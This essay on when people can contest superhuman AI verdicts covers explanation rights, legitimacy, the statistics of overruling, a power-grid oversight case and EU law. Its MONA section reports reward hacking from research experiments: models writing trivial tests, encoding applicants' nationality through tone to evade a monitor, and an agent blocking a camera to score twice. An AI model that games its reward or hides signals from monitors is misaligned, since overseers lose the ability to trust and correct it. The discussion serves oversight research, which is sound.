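Even Raz left room for rejecting some directives. He distinguished great mistakes from clear ones, using the example of a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until somebody adds the numbers again. A system that approves a bridge for heavy lorries but not for lighter ones has made a clear mistake in this sense, so a principal can object without seeing any reasons for the verdict.

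Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come before explanation in medicine when nobody understands the underlying causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) recounts London's warning that preferring a less accurate system because it is explainable could leave diseases undiagnosed and put patients through unnecessary tests. Durán and Jongsma (2021) similarly hold that doctors can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because a reliable system recommended it. They judge reliability by test scores, but also by how people built and maintained the system and whether its verdicts make sense to experts. A program that rates criminality from photographs of faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

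People can also object to results without knowing the reasons behind them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, since the reasons people want may be impossible to extract. In 2020 British schools replaced final exams with calculated grades, which lowered the results of students at underperforming schools. The public objected to that pattern without needing an explanation of any particular student's grade.

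Buijsman replies that a system's accuracy doesn't ensure that people make accurate decisions with it. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time by themselves and 53.9% of the time with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with an AI's help. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

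These experiments show that people can waste or misuse good advice, but they don't show that explanations would fix this. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the chatbot scored higher alone than with people who could question it and read arguments for its answers. Someone who cares only about results could conclude that people should stop interfering. The case for demanding reasons therefore has to rest on something besides accuracy.

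### Being right and having the right to decide

The "expert/boss fallacy" is David Estlund's name for inferring that someone should rule because they know best. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds this distinction between expertise and authority in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates the risk of reoffending, but not to let it determine a sentence. Rost thinks such a limit can hold as long as judges can still exercise independent judgement, which becomes harder as the system's advantage grows.

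Estlund's case against rule by experts relies partly on reasonable disagreement about who the experts are. There is little disagreement about that in chess, where results show who plays best. But a verdict on a bridge may also involve deciding how much delay is worth a small reduction in risk, and a record of correct forecasts doesn't show who is best at deciding that.

John Danaher adapted Estlund's argument to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in and understand the process, and that algorithms can make both harder while improving the results. He doubted that resisting or accommodating such systems would work without sacrificing other things people value about public decisions.

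Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if somebody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. A perfectly benevolent system would therefore dominate a city that had no effective way to contest its decisions. Being able to dismiss the system would help, but Rost argues that people also need to be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary, which requires some grasp of the grounds for it.

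Other philosophers start from what institutions owe the people they affect. Reuben Binns, whom Huang and Grote quote, argued in 2018 that institutions should be able to justify their decisions by common principles, without relying on controversial claims that citizens could reasonably reject. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* opens with Josef K., who in Kafka's *The Trial* is arrested and executed without ever learning the charge. In a real case, Washington, D.C., used a complex, secret model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

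Vredenburgh argues that explanations protect *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to represent your interests to decision-makers, adapt to the rules and get mistakes corrected. The right she defends applies to institutions that people can't realistically avoid, like the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, and not to a chess program that a player can close.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, distinguishes what power achieves, how people use it, and who has the right to use it. Good results address only the first. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. If one of them orders you to pick up litter, you can't tell whether they have authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

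Lazar also answers London directly, arguing that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, simply because he is a dictator. Unexplained medical advice is more acceptable because trials can verify it, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Governments and companies that use algorithms often can't offer any of these assurances.

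Lazar also compares a community that relies on opaque systems to someone who makes every decision by horoscope. Even if things go well, Lazar thinks, this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the horoscope reader is just lucky, whereas someone who follows a system with an excellent record has a good reason to follow it. But the system's follower still doesn't know why any particular piece of advice is right, so Lazar's modest claim that they are less self-determining seems correct.

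But Lazar doesn't demand a reason for every verdict. He thinks institutions can often meet their duty by explaining the decision system, including its rules, its data and who is responsible for it. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent people demands to repay benefits, using an income-averaging method that it should not have used. Once a court case revealed the method, people could object to it without examining each demand separately.

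Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people generally have a right to an explanation, whether of a single decision or of a whole system. They argue that such explanations are usually unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a worse way than the alternatives to get what people want from them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. These cases may be less rare with superhuman verdicts, because often no human expert could catch the mistake another way.

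*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities give intelligible explanations. This matters to a government that needs cooperation, but it doesn't show that the decisions are justified, because a persuasive false explanation might win just as much acceptance.

These arguments justify demanding reasons when a system has power over people, especially when those people can't avoid the system. They don't give a chess player or a mathematician grounds to complain about a program that only gives good answers, and not all of them require a reason for every verdict. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar nevertheless argues that researchers should aim to prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI systems, because such systems would very likely govern without legitimacy even if they reliably served human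 interests.

### Letting someone else assess the reasons

Principals seldom assess reasons by themselves. Members of parliament can't audit a ministry's accounts, so they rely on auditors. Vredenburgh wants free experts to provide the explanations that people have a right to. Huang and Grote also rely on experts to vouch for a model's general reliability, but expect the person affected by a particular decision to find the mistake in it.

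Central banks show how delegated assessment can work. Rost describes how legislators, helped by staff economists, question central bankers about their policy, check whether inflation met its target, and replace the bank's leaders if necessary. These checks are fairly independent, so legislators can still replace the governor of a bank that explains itself badly. Rost expects the checks to weaken together with a superhuman system, because each needs somebody who can judge the system's performance without its help.

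The principal therefore doesn't need to assess the reasons personally, as long as someone can do it for them. Many verdicts meet this condition, such as the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which experts understand and most people never will. But if no human expert can assess a verdict, another machine has to, and the principal may then simply be trusting that machine's track record as well.

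The Riemann proof is an important exception. Mathematicians could demand the proof, run independent checkers on it, and refuse to accept it if a step failed, without understanding the argument. If assessing reasons means understanding them, this case shows that a principal can reject a verdict on grounds specific to it without assessing its reasons. If running a trustworthy checker counts as assessment, the proof came with reasons that people could assess. Either way, it seems that people could hold the system to account for its theorem, because they could test this particular verdict and it could have failed.

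### Whether people ask too much of machines

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold machines to a double standard. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and the reasons judges give may be rationalisations, yet people accept those reasons. Lazar replies that courts can show what procedure a judge followed, what evidence the judge used and whether similar cases had similar results, without knowing the judge's private motives. Algorithmic decisions could meet the same demands. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that machines should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

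Two features of superhuman systems support asking more of them. There may be no human equal to give a second opinion, and one system can influence decisions in many places. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS can influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions, which no single judge could do, so one mistake in such a program can spread much further than a judge's mistake.

Neither feature is specific to machines. Both would be equally good grounds for asking more of a human genius whose reasoning nobody else could follow and who decided every bail application in the country. Equal treatment is also consistent with London's point about aspirin. If people accept an unexplained drug because trials show that it works, they should accept an unexplained program on equally good evidence, at least when patients are free to refuse it.

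### How many verdicts have no reasons that people can assess

Nobody has counted how many superhuman verdicts come without reasons that people can assess. The share probably varies a lot between fields, and even two verdicts on the same question may differ in whether they come with such reasons.

| Verdict | What someone can assess | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The knight capture in the opening trap wins a rook | Every legal reply after Black blocks the check | No |
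| The bridge is unsafe because a pier has cracked through | The crack | No |
| The bridge is safe | The stated reasons, but not whether the system missed something | Partly |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | The formal statement and the result of the checkers | Only if assessing a proof means understanding it |
| Move 37 is a good move | Continuations that end in another evaluation | Yes |

Rost expects the problem to be much more general. He distinguishes *opacity*, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from *incomprehensibility*, where they could see all of it and still not follow it. Better tools can fix only opacity. He thinks incomprehensibility will be normal for superintelligent systems, because a system restricted to reasoning that people can follow would lose its advantage.

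Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But in that case, Robbins says, they could write an ordinary program to apply those considerations and wouldn't need modern AI.

Neither argument fully accounts for how much harder it can be to find a good reason than to recognise one. A beginner knows that losing a rook is bad, but that knowledge isn't enough to find the move that wins one. A chess engine's advantage there comes from searching, and showing the result doesn't reduce it. Rost's argument is stronger when the advantage lies in judging a whole position, as it probably does with move 37.

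Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that reasons may also be scarce in decisions where nobody can list the right criteria in advance and people have to discover them along the way. Choosing a company's next chief executive might be an example. In such decisions, they say, neither people nor AI can give explanations that are both true and independently checkable without losing accuracy. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require an explanation in particular cases.

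It also matters when the reasons arrive. Mathematicians may eventually explain the Riemann proof, and they lose little by waiting. A city with lorries at the bridge has to act on the reasons it has today, so a good explanation in ten years would come too late to help it question the verdict.

### When the power to overrule does harm

Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts and 10 are wrong. Reviewers who can't assess its reasons overturn any verdict that looks wrong to them. They correct 5 of the 10 errors, but they also overturn about 50 of the 990 correct verdicts.

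| | No power to overrule | Reviewers can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts left in place | 10 | 5 |
| Correct verdicts overturned | 0 | 49.5 |
| Total errors | 10 | 54.5 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 94.5% |

The reviewers remove five errors and add about 50. This happens even though they are ten times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a correct one, because there are 99 times as many correct verdicts.

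Let *e* be the share of the system's verdicts that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers overturn, and *f* the share of correct verdicts they overturn. Overruling improves accuracy only if

$$h\,e > f\,(1-e), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad e > \frac{f}{h+f}$$

With *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, these reviewers would help only if the system were wrong more than 9.1% of the time. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, they can overturn at most five of the 990 correct verdicts in every 1,000 without adding more errors than they remove. Assessing the system's reasons could keep them within that limit by letting them drop objections that turn out to be mistaken.

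Accuracy also weights all errors equally. In this example, overruling is still worthwhile if each error the reviewers remove would have done more than 9.9 times as much harm as each error they add. A needless detour does much less harm than a collapse, so this is plausible if the reviewers only close bridges that the system rated safe, but not if they also reopen bridges that it rated unsafe.

The power to overrule also offers some protection if the system gets worse. If its error rate rose to 20%, the same reviewers would remove 100 errors from 1,000 verdicts and add only 40. They could also object when a system pursues the wrong goal perfectly, a problem that measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal.

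Pettit's supporters would want the city to keep the power to overrule the system even if it never improved a decision, because without it the city depends on the system's goodwill. They could still accept the city using this power sparingly rather than whenever a reviewer disagrees, though if the reviewers always defer, it becomes doubtful whether they have any real control.

Control is also different from answerability. A city that can switch off a system has power over it, but the system has still given no account of its verdict. The reviewers, in turn, have power over other people. Suppose they overturn a correct verdict that a bridge is safe, and an ambulance has to take a longer route. The patient's family can ask the reviewers to justify closing the bridge. If the reviewers can say only that the verdict looked wrong to them, they have given no better account than the system did, and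 they have a worse record of being right.

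## What oversight can rest on when no contestable reason exists

People who can't assess a system's reasons have ways to oversee it other than overturning its verdicts on instinct, which can do more harm than good. An invented case shows how five of these other methods would work.

A regional grid operator's AI system recommends switching off a healthy high-voltage line every winter evening. Switching off a line can sometimes help, though it sounds like a mistake, because electricity spreads over every available route and one line can pull power into a part of the network that is already crowded. The system estimates that the change would save €1 million and make blackouts less likely. The operator's engineers can confirm the saving, but they can't follow why blackouts would be less likely, because that depends on how the system weighs millions of combinations of faults and weather. Of the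 system's last 100 recommendations, 97 turned out well.

### Acting only on verdicts people can assess

Under the strictest arrangement, the operator leaves the line on until its engineers understand why switching it off is safe. The engineers can then dispute the reasons for everything the operator does. They may still approve a bad change because they find a faulty reason convincing, and the operator can't make any good change they don't understand.

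Developers can also build this restriction into training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind for doing so. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It modifies reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges a step by its own reward plus all the rewards that follow, though it often gives later ones less weight. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

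$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \cdots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

*r*ᵢ is the reward for step *i*, and *T* is the last step. *a*ᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much step *i* will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step led to. A system trained this way gets no reward for a step that helps only through a later trick, unless the overseer can see in advance why the step looks useful.

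Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, however easy, and for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program would pass. Its rewards were high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards and wrote better programs.

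In another task, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused each loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

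The third task was a simple simulation in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice, but with MONA it did not.

MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the loan model finish each case and used the result as the approval, the nationality trick returned. An engineer who approves switching off the line because the system's own forecast looks good has therefore not assessed the step as MONA requires.

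MONA also can't prevent a bad action that needs only one step, such as flattering a user. And it gives up strategies whose early steps make no sense to the overseer, however well they would work. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with it. If KataGo's evaluation is correct and other moves were about as good, AlphaGo would have lost little. Because MONA gives up such strategies, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

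A grid system trained with MONA would probably never learn to recommend switching off the line. An operator that rejects the recommendation can at least keep it on file, and its engineers may work out the reason later.

### What refusing costs

An obvious objection is that an operator that rejects whatever its engineers can't follow is paying for a superhuman system and discarding its most superhuman advice. The operator could keep the part of that advice whose reasons are hard to find but easy to recognise, but it would lose the rest.

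Farquhar and colleagues reply that when a system uses a strategy nobody understands, people generally can't tell whether it has found something good that they missed or something bad that its scoring rule mistakenly rewards. The problem doesn't arise in Go, where the rules settle who has won. But a grid system's score comes from a formula that somebody wrote to describe a good grid, and that formula may be wrong.

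This reply is right about any single recommendation. It doesn't follow that the operator should refuse them all, because it may know how such recommendations turn out as a group. Let *p* be the share that are good, *G* the average gain from a good one and *L* the average loss from a bad one. Following them is better on average than refusing them if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{L}{G} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

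If 97% of the verdicts are good and each good one is worth €1 million, following them all pays as long as a bad one costs less than about €32 million on average. A large blackout could cost far more.

The 97% figure may also be too high for baffling recommendations, since it comes mostly from changes that the engineers understood. If only 80% of the baffling recommendations are good, the limit falls to €4 million. An operator that has never followed one doesn't know which figure to use, and will have trouble finding out as long as it keeps refusing. Refusing therefore makes most sense when one failure could be ruinous. If failures do little damage and are easy to see, the operator can follow some of the recommendations and learn how often they are good.

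### Disputing the goal and the data

Mathematicians who couldn't follow the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could still check that its formal statement matched the hypothesis. The operator can likewise ask what its system was optimizing for and what information it had.

Suppose the system's goal was to minimise the average time customers spend without power. The grid has 300,000 customers, and switching off the line would cut the average from 60 minutes a year to 50. But 900 homes in one valley would go from 60 minutes a year to 600, and they are too few to affect the average much. The residents can object without knowing any engineering, and they can be right even though the system achieved the goal it was given.

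A technician might object to the data instead. Perhaps a temporary cable has replaced a damaged one, and the system's files still list the old cable's higher capacity. The operator can correct the entry and ask again. If the system now recommends leaving the line on, the technician has overturned the earlier recommendation without learning how the system weighs faults.

The main drawback is that people have to spell out what they want. Somebody has to decide how much extra time without power in the valley is acceptable for a given improvement in the city, and defend that decision in public. People also tend to notice a missing goal only when they see a result they dislike. The residents wouldn't have known to object if nobody had broken the forecast down by area.

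This arrangement works better in mathematics than on a power grid. Once mathematicians agree on the formal statement, Lean checks everything else. The grid operator has nothing comparable to check the system's reasoning, so the recommendation could be wrong even if the goal and the data are right.

### Giving the challenge to an independent body

A regulator could use its own AI system to search for a combination of faults that would cause a blackout with the line off. This would make debate between machines a permanent institution. Suppose the regulator's system finds that a transformer failure during a hard frost would cut off the city. The operator's engineers can test that objection by running the one case through an ordinary simulator, even though they still can't assess the original recommendation.

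A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the searcher, like the opponent in a debate, is capable and independent. A regulator that bought its system from the same developer could easily have the same blind spots, and a separate system of similar ability would be expensive.

The regulator also needs access to AI systems. Under the July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, the European Commission's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to give it access to their systems and explain them. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors, and fine companies that don't comply. These powers would let auditors examine a system, but they would still need tools that can find mistakes they can't find themselves.

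The challenger's incentives matter too. Farquhar and colleagues consider letting a more capable predictor advise the overseer, such as a market where traders bet on how well an AI system will score. In their loan task, traders might spot the hidden signals about nationality and correctly bet on a high score without telling anyone that the model was cheating. A regulator should therefore reward its system for exposing harm, rather than for predicting how well the operator's system will score.

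### Small steps that people can undo

The operator could also test the recommendation. It might switch off the line for an hour on a mild night, with staff ready to switch it back on, and compare the results with the forecast. If all went well, it could try longer periods and colder nights. Engineers could dispute the forecast by pointing to the measurements, and customers could report outages. The operator would lose part of the saving during the tests.

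Like track records, trials are poor at revealing rare dangers. Suppose keeping the line off causes a blackout only in conditions that occur on one evening in 1,000. A trial of 90 evenings has a 91% chance of missing them. If the blackout comes, it may spread before anyone can switch the line back on. Some plans also can't be tried in parts. If the system recommends switching the line off only after the operator has moved a transformer, doing half the plan could be worse than doing all or none of it.

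Farquhar and colleagues' experiments suggest that training the system on the results of trials carries another risk. The agent in the box task learned to block the camera because that raised its score. A grid system trained on outage reports could learn to prefer changes that cause outages nobody reports. The operator can reduce this risk by getting its outage figures from a source the system can't influence.

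Liability for harm can support this arrangement. If the operator or developer has to pay for a blackout, the people who know most about the system have a reason to look for its mistakes. Victims can get compensation even if nobody can explain what went wrong, provided the law doesn't require them to prove fault. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, being unable to explain an AI-influenced decision can count against a producer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026.

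But liability gives a company too little reason for caution when the harm could exceed what it can pay. If a blackout costs €2 billion and the operator can pay at most €200 million, other people bear nine tenths of the loss. Liability can also make a company too cautious. An operator that has to pay when it follows bad advice, but not when it ignores good advice, will tend to ignore advice to switch off a power line.

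### Authority within limits

Finally, the operator could let the system switch lines without asking, as long as it obeys certain rules. For example, the rules might forbid having more than two lines off at once, loading any cable above 90% of its capacity or changing the supply to a hospital. People would no longer dispute each decision. Engineers and the public could argue about the rules, auditors could check whether the system had obeyed them, and the operator's board could withdraw its permission to switch lines.

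Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for software that manages data centres, which can take any action inside a "safe envelope". They point out that this works only in well-understood settings, where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to reach any given result. On a large grid, a long series of permitted switching actions could create a dangerous situation that no rule covers.

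The ability to withdraw the system's authority can also disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose the system runs the grid so efficiently that the operator sells its reserve generators, and over the years the engineers who used to run the grid by hand retire. The board can still vote to switch the system off, but doing so on a cold January evening would leave people without power. To keep a real choice, the operator has to pay for spare capacity and regular practice at running the grid by hand, which uses up some of the system's savings. It should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the system's authority, such as a broken rule or more outages than the system forecast, because otherwise the board may act on a hunch or never act.

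### One bad recommendation under each arrangement

Suppose switching off the line is a bad idea. Refusing to act without a reason that people can assess would keep the line on, whatever the problem was. How well the other arrangements would work depends on the problem.

| What is wrong | Disputing goal and data | Independent body | Small steps | Authority within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valley loses power too often | Catches it if someone checks the forecast by area | Catches it only if asked to look at local outages | Probably catches it within a winter | Catches it only if a rule covers local outages |
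| The files overstate a cable's capacity | Catches it if someone checks the cable | Misses it if it uses the same files | May catch it if the cable overheats | Misses it, because the 90% rule uses the same figure |
| A rare combination of faults causes a blackout | Misses it | Catches it if the search finds that combination | Probably misses it | Misses it until the blackout happens |

The arrangements catch different mistakes, so the operator would do well to combine them. It could check the goal and the data, have the regulator search for dangerous faults, and only then try switching off the line for short periods. The search should come before the trial because the trial is unlikely to reveal a rare danger and could cause the blackout people are worried about. This process would be too expensive for minor changes, so the operator would need a simpler rule for those.

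### What European law requires

European law already gives people some rights to an explanation, mainly for decisions about them personally. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

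The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what people need in order to use these rights. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be clear and concise enough for her to contest the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, and a company can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

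The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK suggested her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. The Court of Justice said that, if so, the company had to explain how it reached the result that counted against her.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on certain "high-risk" AI systems that significantly affect someone in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*.

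Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendment kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, so it is doubtful that anyone can enforce Article 86 before then. Even then, the Act will cover most systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

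Neither law would help the valley's residents. The recommendation to switch off the line isn't a decision about any of them as individuals, and it doesn't use their personal data. Article 86 also excludes safety components in the electricity supply, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes.

Maria, the loan applicant whose income a clerk typed incorrectly, is in a better position. If the bank answered her request for an explanation by saying that its model judges 95% of borrowers correctly, that answer would not meet the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because it doesn't tell her which of her data the model used or how. It would probably fail under Article 86 too, since the model's record is the same for every applicant and can hardly be a main element of the decision about her. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*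 (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively.

The bank might still comply without understanding its model. The Court of Justice said that a national court could accept an explanation of how far the result would have changed if the data had been different. The bank can produce this explanation by changing Maria's data and running the model again, and it could expose the mistake in her recorded income. But if her data were correct, the explanation would give her no way to judge whether the model was right to refuse her.

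Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably goes further and supports rights to submit new facts, to try other values in the model and to learn whether equally good models disagree. A bank could provide all of this even if nobody could follow its model's reasoning. They add that it may be questionable for a company to automate decisions at all if it can't give people enough support to contest them.

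Abiri suggests substitutes for cases where a company can't explain each decision, such as publishing the system's general principles and offering people a second review. Abiri also suggests a short letter giving reasons for important decisions, but this would be risky for a verdict that nobody understands. The law requires the company to explain what it actually did, and the company might instead send a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.
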